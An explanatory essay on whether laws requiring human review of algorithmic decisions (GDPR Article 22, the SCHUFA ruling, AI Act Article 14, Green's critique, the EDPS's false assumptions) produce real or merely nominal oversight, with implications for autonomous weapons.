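# Legally required human oversight of algorithms: evidence that it becomes nominal, and what that means for autonomous weapons

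## What human oversight laws require and how to tell whether they work

Courts, insurers, police forces and child-welfare offices use algorithms in decisions that can take away people's liberty, medical treatment or children. Many laws allow this only if a person reviews the algorithm's output, approves it, or can at least override it, as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act provides for high-risk systems. Such a rule is a human oversight mandate, and the person who does the checking, whether a judge, doctor, police officer or soldier, is the reviewer.

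According to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022), lawmakers hope that human oversight will combine an algorithm's accuracy and consistency with an official's discretion to treat unusual cases differently. This oversight applies to individual cases, as when a judge looks at a defendant's risk score and decides whether to follow it. A public debate over whether the court should use risk scores at all is a different kind of control.

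A law can ensure that a person reviews an algorithm's output, but it is much less certain that the person will catch its mistakes. Oversight is nominal when review satisfies the rule on paper but does not reliably correct errors. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) therefore define effective oversight as oversight that makes harm from the system less likely and less severe. They warn in particular about arrangements that make reviewers responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

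The problem extends beyond courts and clinics to weapons that pick their own targets, which states are also arguing over. If law can make human review effective, states might govern these weapons through rules on how people and machines interact, such as what the operator sees, how long the operator has to decide, and who may refuse. If law cannot do this, one argument for prohibiting the weapons becomes stronger. Another argument for prohibition applies even if human review works perfectly. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, calls for a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people because machines should not decide who lives or dies.

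### Approving a decision and supervising one

Suppose a bank's software drafts credit refusals, and an officer must sign each one before it is sent. Another program at the bank blocks suspicious card payments automatically, while an analyst monitors it and can release a payment. The usual labels put the officer "in the loop" and the analyst "on the loop". Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, find this spatial picture unhelpful and propose a causal test of whether the process would still produce decisions without the person. No refusal would go out without the officer, but the program would keep blocking payments without the analyst, who can redirect the process but isn't necessary to it.

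The scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000 places these arrangements at adjacent levels. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves. At level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time. Baum and Laux argue that the two levels differ in kind, and they seem right, because a reviewer who fails to respond halts the process at level 5 but lets everything through at level 6.

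*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a person "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews performance in aggregate. Some machines allow little other oversight. In an example from Baum and Laux, a car's emergency braking works too fast for anyone to step in, but a person can adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

Baum and Laux dispute that the gate, which requires a person to approve every decision, is the safer design. Someone who clicks "approve" on every case without judging any of them is required by the process but provides no oversight. A supervisor with the preparation and power to intervene may protect people better, although Gaube and colleagues point out that people are poor at long stretches of passive watching.

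Whether oversight works therefore depends less on the reviewer's position than on the working conditions. For a radiologist checking software that looks for bleeding in head scans, Gaube and colleagues say the relevant signs must be available on the screen, and the radiologist must notice them and read them correctly. The radiologist then needs the authority, skill and time to change the report. If any of these is missing, the radiologist may still sign the report, but the signature no longer shows that the software's output was properly checked. Formal authority can also mean little in practice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that an override not harm the career of a reviewer whose employer counts cases per hour.

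### How reviewers go wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) divides it into errors of omission and errors of commission. People make an error of omission when they fail to act because the system gave no alert, as when a driver changes lanes without looking because the blind-spot light stayed dark. Acting on the system's bad advice, such as following a satnav past a "road closed" sign, is an error of commission.

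Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results. For example, a driver might ignore a satnav after it once led them into a traffic jam, even though its routes are faster on most days.

Selective adherence means following advice mainly when it agrees with what one already believes. For example, a driver who hates motorways trusts the satnav when it suggests back roads and calls it broken when it suggests the motorway. This is more harmful in a welfare office, where the prior belief may be a prejudice about the applicant, and a matching score then makes that prejudice seem supported by evidence.

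These failures are hard to regulate together because a warning that makes one reviewer defer less may lead another to ignore good advice. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes automation bias as over-compliance and algorithm aversion as under-compliance. It reports earlier findings that complex tasks and time pressure can increase over-reliance, while having to answer to others for a decision reduces it. Selective adherence is even harder to detect from averages, because a reviewer can defer too much about some people and too little about others while their overall rate of deference looks reasonable.

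Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera in which people made more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. If that holds in offices and command posts, improving an algorithm makes the person overseeing it worse at catching its remaining mistakes.

### Four measures of real oversight

To tell whether a mandate works, one can look at how often reviewers override the algorithm, whether those overrides are right, how long reviewers spend on each case, and whether the person and the algorithm together do better than either alone. The override rate is the easiest of these to collect and also the easiest to misread.

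Suppose an algorithm makes 1,000 yes/no decisions and gets 100 wrong, and a reviewer reverses 50 of the 1,000. If all 50 were wrong, 50 errors remain. If the reviewer picks the 50 at random, the reversals fix about 5 errors and create about 45 new ones, leaving about 140.

| Where the overrides fall | Errors fixed | New errors | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overrides at all | 0 | 0 | 100 |
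| All 50 on errors | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Half on errors | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| At random | 5 | 45 | 140 |
| None on errors | 0 | 50 | 150 |

Every row except the top one has the same 95% agreement rate, even though one reviewer halves the number of errors and another raises it by half. The reviewer who overrides at random does worse than one who approves every case without reading it, so nominal oversight is not the worst possible outcome.

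In general, if the algorithm makes *E* errors and the reviewer overrides *k* decisions, of which *h* were errors, then *E* − *h* of the original errors remain and the reviewer adds *k* − *h* new ones. The total is *E* + *k* − 2*h*, so review reduces errors only when more than half of the overrides are right. In the example, the reviewer has to pick out errors five times better than chance just to keep the total from rising. A more accurate algorithm makes this harder. If it makes 20 errors in 1,000 decisions, a random override hits an error one time in fifty, so the reviewer has to do twenty-five times better than chance.

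This count weights all errors equally, though some often do more harm than others. If a wrongful yes does ten times the harm of a wrongful no, a reviewer who only changes yes to no prevents as much harm as they cause when one override in eleven is right. This is a strong reason for caution when "yes" means a strike on a building, since the operator can often still order the strike later but can never undo it, and a much weaker one for a crew with an enemy missile on the way.

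Checking whether overrides are right requires comparing them with the correct answer, which many studies do not do. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. Eight reported how often participants agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often participants changed their minds after seeing its advice. Neither figure shows whether participants were right to follow the advice. Two other measures come closer to showing this. They count how often people who began with a wrong answer switched to the AI's correct one, and how often people who began with the correct answer kept it when the AI was wrong.

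Both need a record of what the person thought before seeing the advice. Experimenters collected one in 20 of the 22 studies. An office that prints the score at the top of the file cannot find out afterwards what the person would have thought without it. The correct answer may also never be known. For example, a judge who detains a defendant never learns whether that defendant would have returned for trial. And 20 of the 22 studies recruited novices, so their results are an unreliable guide to what judges or officers would do.

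Time per case is a cruder measure but harder to dispute. A reviewer who clears 400 files in an eight-hour day has an average of 72 seconds for each, so they can't be reading files that take ten minutes to read. Long reviews are weaker evidence, because a reviewer can spend an hour on a case and still defer to the algorithm. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking review time alongside rejection rates and the reasons for rejection, and also studying individual cases closely, since a high correction rate does not by itself mean good oversight.

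The most demanding test is whether the person and the algorithm together do better than either would alone. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of ambition: a person who takes over when the system fails, a person who detects its errors, and a pair that outperforms both its members. Suppose that 30 of the 50 overrides in the example correct errors and the other 20 introduce new ones. The pair then makes 90 errors, fewer than the algorithm's 100. But if the reviewer working alone would have made only 80, the office would make fewer errors without the algorithm.

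Such disappointing results seem to be common. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which combinations of humans and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two. Review can still be useful, since the pair may have beaten the algorithm alone when the person was better. But adding a person made results worse when the algorithm was better, and lawmakers who mandate review should worry about that case.

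*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared people working unaided with people who had an AI's help on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence. On the 46 questions the AI got right, one form of help raised human accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9%. On the 76 it got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. The help therefore improved accuracy most where the AI needed no correcting. But accuracy did not measurably fall when the AI was wrong, so the result does not prove that people deferred to it blindly.

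### Prohibiting weapons or regulating their use

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A UN expert group, the CCW GGE on LAWS, has been drafting a similar definition. Under its *Rolling Text* (2025), a weapon can still qualify if an operator set the parameters of the target in advance, much as a person tunes the emergency brake. With a decision-support system, the software recommends or ranks targets and a person formally decides on each. How much this differs from an autonomous weapon in practice depends on whether the person's approval is more than nominal.

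A prohibition would outlaw some or all autonomous weapons, regardless of the quality of their displays or their operators' training. Human-machine interaction rules would permit them subject to requirements for the interface (the displays, alerts and controls through which a person sees and directs the system) and for the operator's training, workload, time and authority. Training alone would probably not be enough, because *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even in users as highly trained as pilots.

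A treaty could contain both, if states ever negotiate one. Stanciuc reported in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (2026) that the UN talks ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty and will go on until 2028. Much of the argument is about "meaningful human control", a disputed standard that requires people to have real, not formal, control over the use of force. In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack such control. The draft at that point required states to preserve human judgment but did not make clear that a weapon that rules it out is unlawful.

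## Forty-one oversight policies and the European rule on solely automated decisions

Green collected 41 documents from around the world to find out what lawmakers expect of reviewers. Twenty-three were laws or bills and eight were official guidance. The other ten were manuals, policies and court rulings about two disputed kinds of American risk score, one used in criminal courts and the other by the child-welfare office of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Green found the documents by searching for recent legislation on AI and privacy, following up academic papers and news stories, and reading what the scores' vendors and managers had published. Green then looked for each document's central principle of oversight, without setting categories in advance, and found three.

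Twenty documents, all laws or bills, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Another fourteen emphasise that an official keeps discretion. Canada's federal directive, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when the stakes are high. Northpointe encouraged staff to override COMPAS, the score it developed to predict whether a defendant will be arrested within two years, where their professional judgment differed. The last seven documents ask for "meaningful" human input, as a Washington State law does when agencies use facial recognition in important decisions. None defines the word precisely, but together they suggest that reviewers must be able to disagree with the algorithm, must understand how it works, and must weigh everything relevant to the case instead of relying on the score.

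These counts describe Green's collection better than they describe the world's laws. Eleven of the twenty "solely" documents are the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its sister directive for police, and nine national laws that put the GDPR into effect. The other nine, from countries as different as Brazil and Uganda, contain similar restrictions. The most common approach therefore comes largely from one European rule. Ten of the fourteen "discretion" documents concern the American scores, which Green chose because they were controversial. This does little to weaken the argument, which depends on whether the three approaches work, not on how common each one is.

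### Why Green thinks the policies fail

Green mainly objects that people cannot perform the oversight these policies require. A restriction on solely automated decisions does not cover many of the systems that people protest about, because courts and child-welfare offices already leave the final decision to an official. Many of these laws also let people request human review after an automated decision, but by then the harm has begun, and many of those affected don't know they can request it.

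Giving officials discretion doesn't guarantee that they use it well. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often depart from risk scores, but frequently to detain people whose scores favored release. Green isn't optimistic about the components of "meaningful" review either. In some experiments, explanations made people trust wrong advice more, and training reduced automation bias without removing it.

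One reason to expect this is that agencies usually buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. Green argues that judging the quality of a prediction is harder than making one. That is true when the reviewer and the algorithm work from the same file, but less so when the reviewer has information the algorithm lacks. A caseworker who has just spoken to the family can spot an absurd score without understanding the model, and child-welfare staff in Allegheny County did correct many faulty scores.

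The second objection, a political one, is that if people believe a reviewer will catch the errors, they have less reason to ask whether the agency should use the algorithm at all. Austria's employment service praised its system for sorting job seekers as objective and precise. When critics pointed to the system's limits, the service called it only a "second opinion" that staff would review. Such an arrangement lets an agency take credit for the algorithm's successes and blame its failures on the employee who approved them.

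Green's example of this is from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man based on a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies that produced the system blamed the officers. The police chief called the investigation sloppy, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer, even though the chief himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the position of such an employee a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame despite having little control over what happened, which protects the technology and those who chose it.

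The Detroit case is a mixed example, because the chief was partly right. A system that is wrong 24 times in 25 can still produce useful leads if detectives check each one, and these detectives did not. But the department's leaders had relied entirely on that check. Green thinks the leaders are more responsible than the detective, and would ban police facial recognition outright.

### *Loomis* and the score that may not matter

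In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis argued before the Wisconsin Supreme Court that a judge had violated his right to due process by considering a COMPAS score at sentencing. The court allowed judges to consider such scores as long as they exercised discretion and did not let the score determine the sentence. It also required a list of known concerns about COMPAS to accompany the scores. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because it found that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

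Green finds this circular. Judges have no reason to see the score if it may only support sentences they would have reached anyway. But to improve sentencing, as the court hoped, the score must change some sentences, and a defendant may then spend longer in prison because of a number the court considered unreliable.

The court could reply that judges weigh many things that inform a sentence without determining it, such as a probation officer's report. The finding that the score made no difference to Loomis could also be read as a reason to uphold his sentence rather than a rule for every later case. On that reading, the score may tip a close decision as long as other evidence supports the result, and the court's reasoning is no longer circular.

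The practical objection still holds, though. In experiments that Green cites, judges, law students and laypeople who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk and less to other considerations. People often don't notice such a change in themselves, so a judge who sincerely reports that the score made no difference may be mistaken. The judge also can't tell from a list of general concerns which scores are wrong.

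### Institutional oversight

Green proposes institutional oversight rather than letting algorithms run unsupervised. The main check would happen before an agency adopts an algorithm, and the agency would bear the burden of proof.

In the first stage, the agency writes a public justification. It must show that the use does not cross a "red line", which would mean it is so harmful that better accuracy would not make it acceptable. The agency then considers how much discretion the decision calls for and how far independent testing supports trust in the algorithm. Green combines these two factors as follows.

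| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit |

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must also show that the combination works. Green suggests testing it first on laypeople, which is quick and cheap, and then on the officials who would use it. Once the system is running, the agency should keep tracking overrides, including whether they differ by race.

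In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the justification, and the agency may not use the algorithm without approval. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had such a procedure for surveillance technology since 2018. City departments must report on the proposed uses and effects, and the city council discusses the report in public before it votes. For American federal agencies, Green would adapt the existing process of publishing a draft rule, taking comments and answering them.

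A council's oversight could become nominal too. Its members may lack the expertise to question a vendor's test results, and a long queue of reports would tempt them to approve each one quickly. The proposal still has an advantage over case-by-case review, because a council decides once, in public and on published evidence, while a reviewer may have to decide hundreds of times a week with nobody watching.

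Green writes that the "vast majority" of studies show people to be unreliable overseers, but does not say how many studies are for and against, and gives no rule for which ones to include. The article cites four experiments with laypeople, two of them co-written by Green, for the claim that people tend to make decisions worse when they override algorithms. The evidence from working officials came largely from American courts, and the Allegheny result pointed the other way.

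The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* describes two later studies of professionals. In one, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and became significantly less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong. In the other, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending and found that they were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones.

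These results make it hard to dismiss over-reliance as a beginner's mistake. Review may still be useful, since a radiologist who is sometimes misled by bad advice may catch enough of the software's other errors to be worth having. Green's stronger claim, that people cannot perform the oversight the policies call for, therefore still goes beyond the evidence. But the case for institutional oversight requires only the weaker claim that nobody can assume review works without testing it, and the later studies support that.

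### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European rule behind many of the documents, binds companies as well as governments. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. This can include a refused loan but normally not a film recommendation.

The right has exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the result.

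All these duties apply only when a decision is "solely" automated. Suppose a lender's software decides 1,000 applications a day. If the lender accepts that these decisions are solely automated, it must qualify for an exception and employ people to hear complaints. It could instead pay a clerk to click "confirm" on every result, which would take 83 minutes a day at five seconds a click. On a literal reading, Article 22 would then no longer apply. Applicants would get the same refusals from the same software but lose the right to have a person review them.

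Regulators saw this early. In 2018 the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of Europe's data-protection authorities, advised that oversight must be meaningful and not "just a token gesture". It said the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Two years later the UK's Information Commissioner added that a decision still falls under Article 22 if someone has only "rubber-stamped" it.

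Both bodies also warned that a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the algorithm too often. A high agreement rate is a reasonable warning sign, but setting a target for lowering it would be dangerous, because a manager could meet the target by asking for more overrides, whether or not they were right.

Guidance does not bind courts, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view. Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud and said its employees had examined the cases. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court did not, because Uber had failed to show that the employees' role was much more than symbolic. An employer that relies on human review to avoid Article 22 should therefore expect to have to prove what the reviewers did.

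Eight months later the EU's Court of Justice took up the problem in a case about credit scoring. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a poor score for a woman, and the lender then refused her a loan. When she asked for details, SCHUFA gave her only a general account of its method and said the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA would owe her no explanation, and the lender, which would owe her one, wouldn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

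After *SCHUFA*, adding a clerk does not automatically take a lender's credit score outside Article 22. Whether the article applies now depends largely on how strongly the lender draws on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. It would be harder to say whether the article covers a score that officials often set aside. Baum and Laux treat it as an open question when a score or ranking legally counts as a decision.

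### The law in late 2026

The UK has since written the regulators' idea into statute. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The lender's clerk's involvement would almost certainly not count as meaningful. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, and ministers can specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful.

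Under the same Act, British organisations no longer need one of the GDPR's exceptions to make solely automated decisions, unless those decisions use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A lender therefore has less reason to hire a token reviewer to keep its decisions from counting as solely automated. But more people now depend on review after the decision, which, as Green objected, helps only those who know about it and can pursue it.

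The EU has moved more slowly. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU data law. One change would have made clear that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. On a strict reading, automating a loan decision is hardly ever necessary, because banks long made these decisions without automation. The digital-rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the rewrite would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

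Governments in the Council of the EU largely resisted these changes. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), their first compromise dropped the changes to Article 22's structure. According to its explanatory note, the second compromise, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), keeps the prohibition and its limited exemptions. It moves the point about contracts to a recital, an explanatory passage that guides how courts read an EU law but is not itself binding.

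The May 2026 draft kept this arrangement and gave the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, the task of setting criteria for Article 22 decisions based on profiling. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, regrets both choices. He thinks that the Commission's clarification was the most useful part of its Article 22 proposal and that the Board tends to read exemptions narrowly.

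The Council of the EU announced its agreed negotiating position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's summary, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, covers personal data, AI training and cookies but does not mention Article 22, so the May draft remains the better guide to what governments want from that article. Talks cannot start until the European Parliament has its own position. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026), and Rudl expects a position in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Until the two sides agree and the new law takes effect, Article 22 keeps its original wording.

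A wider contract exception would probably have a similar effect to the British reform. Fewer lenders would need to pretend that a person decides, and more would automate openly and owe applicants a review on request. Neither the exception nor the reform would make reviewers better at finding mistakes.

### The Supervisor's twelve false assumptions

The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, published a paper on that problem in September 2025. It lists twelve assumptions that people wrongly make about oversight. Two concern the technology, seven concern how people and machines interact, and three concern the reviewers. The paper does not offer a legal interpretation.

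One of the twelve is the belief that nothing is automated as long as a human supervises it, which is also the belief behind the token clerk. The EDPS gives the example of police in Durham, England, who from 2017 used a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers still made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the rating. The paper advises organisations to presume that the system is deciding when reviewers rely heavily on its recommendations, and to build their safeguards accordingly. This resembles the reasoning in *SCHUFA*, but organisations would apply it before anyone sues.

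Another false assumption is that reviewers have the authority to disagree. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could formally change the result, but they had too many clients, too little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. A low override rate in such an office would be weak evidence that the advisers agreed with the algorithm.

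The paper's cases were chosen to illustrate failures, so they can't show how often oversight fails, and some are poor examples. In 2020 England's exam regulator used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS cites this as an example of reviewers lacking authority, because an external advisory group had no power to change the algorithm. But that group was advising on the algorithm's design, not checking individual grades, so the case is closer to the institutional oversight that Green wants, though too weak to work.

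The paper's recommendation that systems explain their decisions is also in tension with its earlier claim that people wrongly assume transparency improves oversight. It acknowledges this and prefers models simple enough for a reviewer to follow over explanations added to an opaque one. With a simple model, the reviewer may see, for instance, that a benefits system ignored a disability, which a summary of the "main factors" would have hidden.

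Some of the EDPS's other remedies would show how well reviewers perform as well as improve their habits. Software for airport baggage screeners inserts images of fictional weapons at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. A welfare office could similarly insert invented files with wrong scores. Because the office would know the right answers, it could measure whether its reviewers find errors, which it usually cannot do with real cases. The EDPS also suggests having a second reviewer judge the case without knowing the first reviewer's decision, to keep the second from deferring to it.

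The EDPS paper borrows a wider scheme from Johann Laux, who starts by distrusting both the reviewers and the machine. Organisations would have to justify each system in a detailed report, rotate the people who oversee it, and publish tests of how well the oversight works. This is close to Green's first stage, although the EDPS keeps human review as one safeguard among several.

It also warns against using reviewers as scapegoats, much as Elish does. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. American accident investigators also criticised Uber, because its system did too little to make sure she was paying attention. Prosecutors charged the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but did not charge the company.

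The last assumption is that reviewers' goals match the purpose of the law. From 2016 to 2019 the Australian government's "Robodebt" scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent debt notices where the two didn't match. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, and the EDPS considers that they had the power and understanding to stop wrong ones. Many approved notices without proper review because managers set targets for the number issued, which clearer screens or longer training would not have changed.

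## Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. It applies at an earlier stage than Article 22 of the GDPR, which depends on whether a person took a real part in a decision.

High-risk systems fall into two groups. Annex I of the Act covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring, education and asylum. The European Commission has estimated that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025).

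The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An army's targeting software therefore does not have to meet Article 14. If civilian police used the same software to identify suspects, the exclusion would not cover that use.

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Six days before that date, the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law separate from the proposal to rewrite Article 22, took effect and postponed them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. There is no record of Article 14 in operation, so all the evidence about how well it will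 work is indirect and comes from experiments and from reviewers who work under other rules.

### The five paragraphs

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the amended text, has five paragraphs. Paragraph 1 requires the systems it covers to be designed, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. This duty falls on the provider, the company that develops a system or has it developed and markets it under its own name.

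Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. Reviewers therefore have to find errors that earlier checks missed, which are likely to be rarer and harder to spot than those the provider removed. They must also look beyond accuracy, because a tool can correctly predict whom a company's managers would have hired and still reproduce the managers' discrimination against women.

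The same paragraph covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. A recruiter who accepts every ranking without reading it is arguably misusing a tool that comes with instructions to review its output, and providers can foresee that some recruiters will do this.

Paragraph 3 requires the strength of the safeguards to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify ones for the deployer (the organisation that uses it) to put in place, or do both. For example, the provider of a hiring tool could hide the tool's ranking until the recruiter has recorded an opinion of the CV, or state in the instructions that recruiters should form an opinion first. The instruction depends on the employer giving recruiters enough time to follow it, whereas the tool hides the ranking even when they are busy.

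Paragraph 4 lists five things the provider must enable reviewers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The right-hand column gives examples of what each could mean for a recruiter.

| Point | What the reviewer must be able to do | Example in a hiring office |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Know that the tool misreads two-column CVs, and notice when it ranks several of them last |
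| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that a high rank can make a weak application look strong |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know that a score of 80 measures similarity to the job description, not an 80% chance of success |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Interview someone the tool ranked 60th |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | Halt a batch of rejection emails before they go out |

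A reviewer could have all five abilities and still do the job badly. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on an earlier account in which an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge, self-control and the right intentions. Points (a) to (c) mostly concern knowledge, and points (d) and (e) concern power. Whether the reviewer is rested and wants to find errors depends largely on the employer.

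Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. How much the second check helps depends on how independent it is. If each person wrongly confirms 30% of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 9%. If the second person defers to the first, the figure stays at 30%.

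The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these fields, a wrong match can lead to arrest or deportation. When police search recorded images for a face, Article 26 still forbids them to take a decision with adverse legal effects based "solely" on the system's output. One officer's confirmation may be enough to satisfy that condition, even if the review is only nominal.

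### Who owes what for a hiring tool

In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank to analyse software that ranks job applicants. The software extracts information from the CVs and the job description, converts it into lists of numbers, and uses these to score candidates by how closely their CVs match the job description. It then draws up a shortlist, from which a recruiter chooses. The system is high-risk because Annex III covers tools that filter applications or evaluate candidates.

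A software company may build such a tool on another company's language model. The software company is then the provider, and must make sure the finished tool meets Article 14 and the Act's other design requirements. The model's developer has its own transparency duties, but these may not give the provider all the information it needs. If the provider does not know which CVs the model tends to misread, it cannot warn the bank, and the recruiter cannot learn the tool's limits. Punzi and colleagues conclude that such gaps can make it hard for the organisation using the tool to oversee it.

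The bank is the deployer. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, it must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the tool, and if it has reason to think that using the tool as instructed creates a risk covered by the Act, it must suspend its use and report the problem. It must also keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses the tool. If the bank controls the tool's input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative.

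Article 26 lets the bank organise its staff as it chooses and sets no limit on how many applications a recruiter handles. One could read "necessary support" as including enough time, but the article does not mention time.

The recruiter has no duties under either article. This is sensible because the companies control the design and the workload, but neither article stops the bank from disciplining the recruiter after a mistake.

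Even a conscientious recruiter may be unable to correct the tool's worst errors. If the tool shortlists 30 of the 600 applicants, the recruiter can remove a weak candidate but never sees the strong one ranked 300th. At five minutes per application, reading the shortlist takes two and a half hours and reading all 600 takes 50. The provider could add 20 randomly chosen rejected applications to the recruiter's screen, and the bank would have to pay for another 100 minutes of reading. Article 14 does not specifically require this, but oversight is hard to call effective when the recruiter cannot see any of the wrongful rejections.

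### Awareness of automation bias

According to Laux and Ruschemeier, Article 14 appears to be the first EU provision to name a cognitive bias, automation bias. They found little in the Act's history to explain why it names only that one. An earlier opinion of the European Parliament had cited experiments and called for safer design and suitable training "to overcome" the bias. The final text requires providers only to enable reviewers to "remain aware" of it.

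A provider could try to meet that duty with a login-screen notice saying that people tend to trust software too much. A recruiter could read and believe the notice every morning, yet still approve wrong rankings because there are 200 more to get through. Knowing about a bias isn't enough to identify which outputs are wrong. Other measures, such as a lighter workload, may reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it.

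Laux and Ruschemeier therefore read point (b) together with paragraph 1. They argue that because oversight must be effective, a provider must take measures that actually make over-reliance less likely. Such measures fit the purpose of the article better than the login notice does. A provider's lawyer could answer that lawmakers could have written "prevent" but chose "remain aware". Until a court decides, relying on the narrower reading is legally risky but not absurd.

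The Act's division of duties also doesn't match the causes of automation bias. Tiredness, workload, training and accountability all affect how much people rely on automation, and the deployer controls most of these. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, yet only the provider's duties mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible that the deployer's duty to assign competent and trained people includes making them aware of the bias. If it doesn't, a software company can be held responsible for the inattention of a bank's recruiters even when the bank has given them too many cases to review properly.

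Naming only automation bias may also lead providers to encourage too much distrust of their tools. A cautious provider could make its tool express doubt about every result, so that reviewers override it more often. The bank then pays for the unnecessary overrides, and some applicants lose places that the tool had rightly given them. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act may reflect a choice to tolerate human errors more readily than a shift of decision-making power to machines. That preference is defensible, but applicants who lose jobs because of mistaken overrides may not share it.

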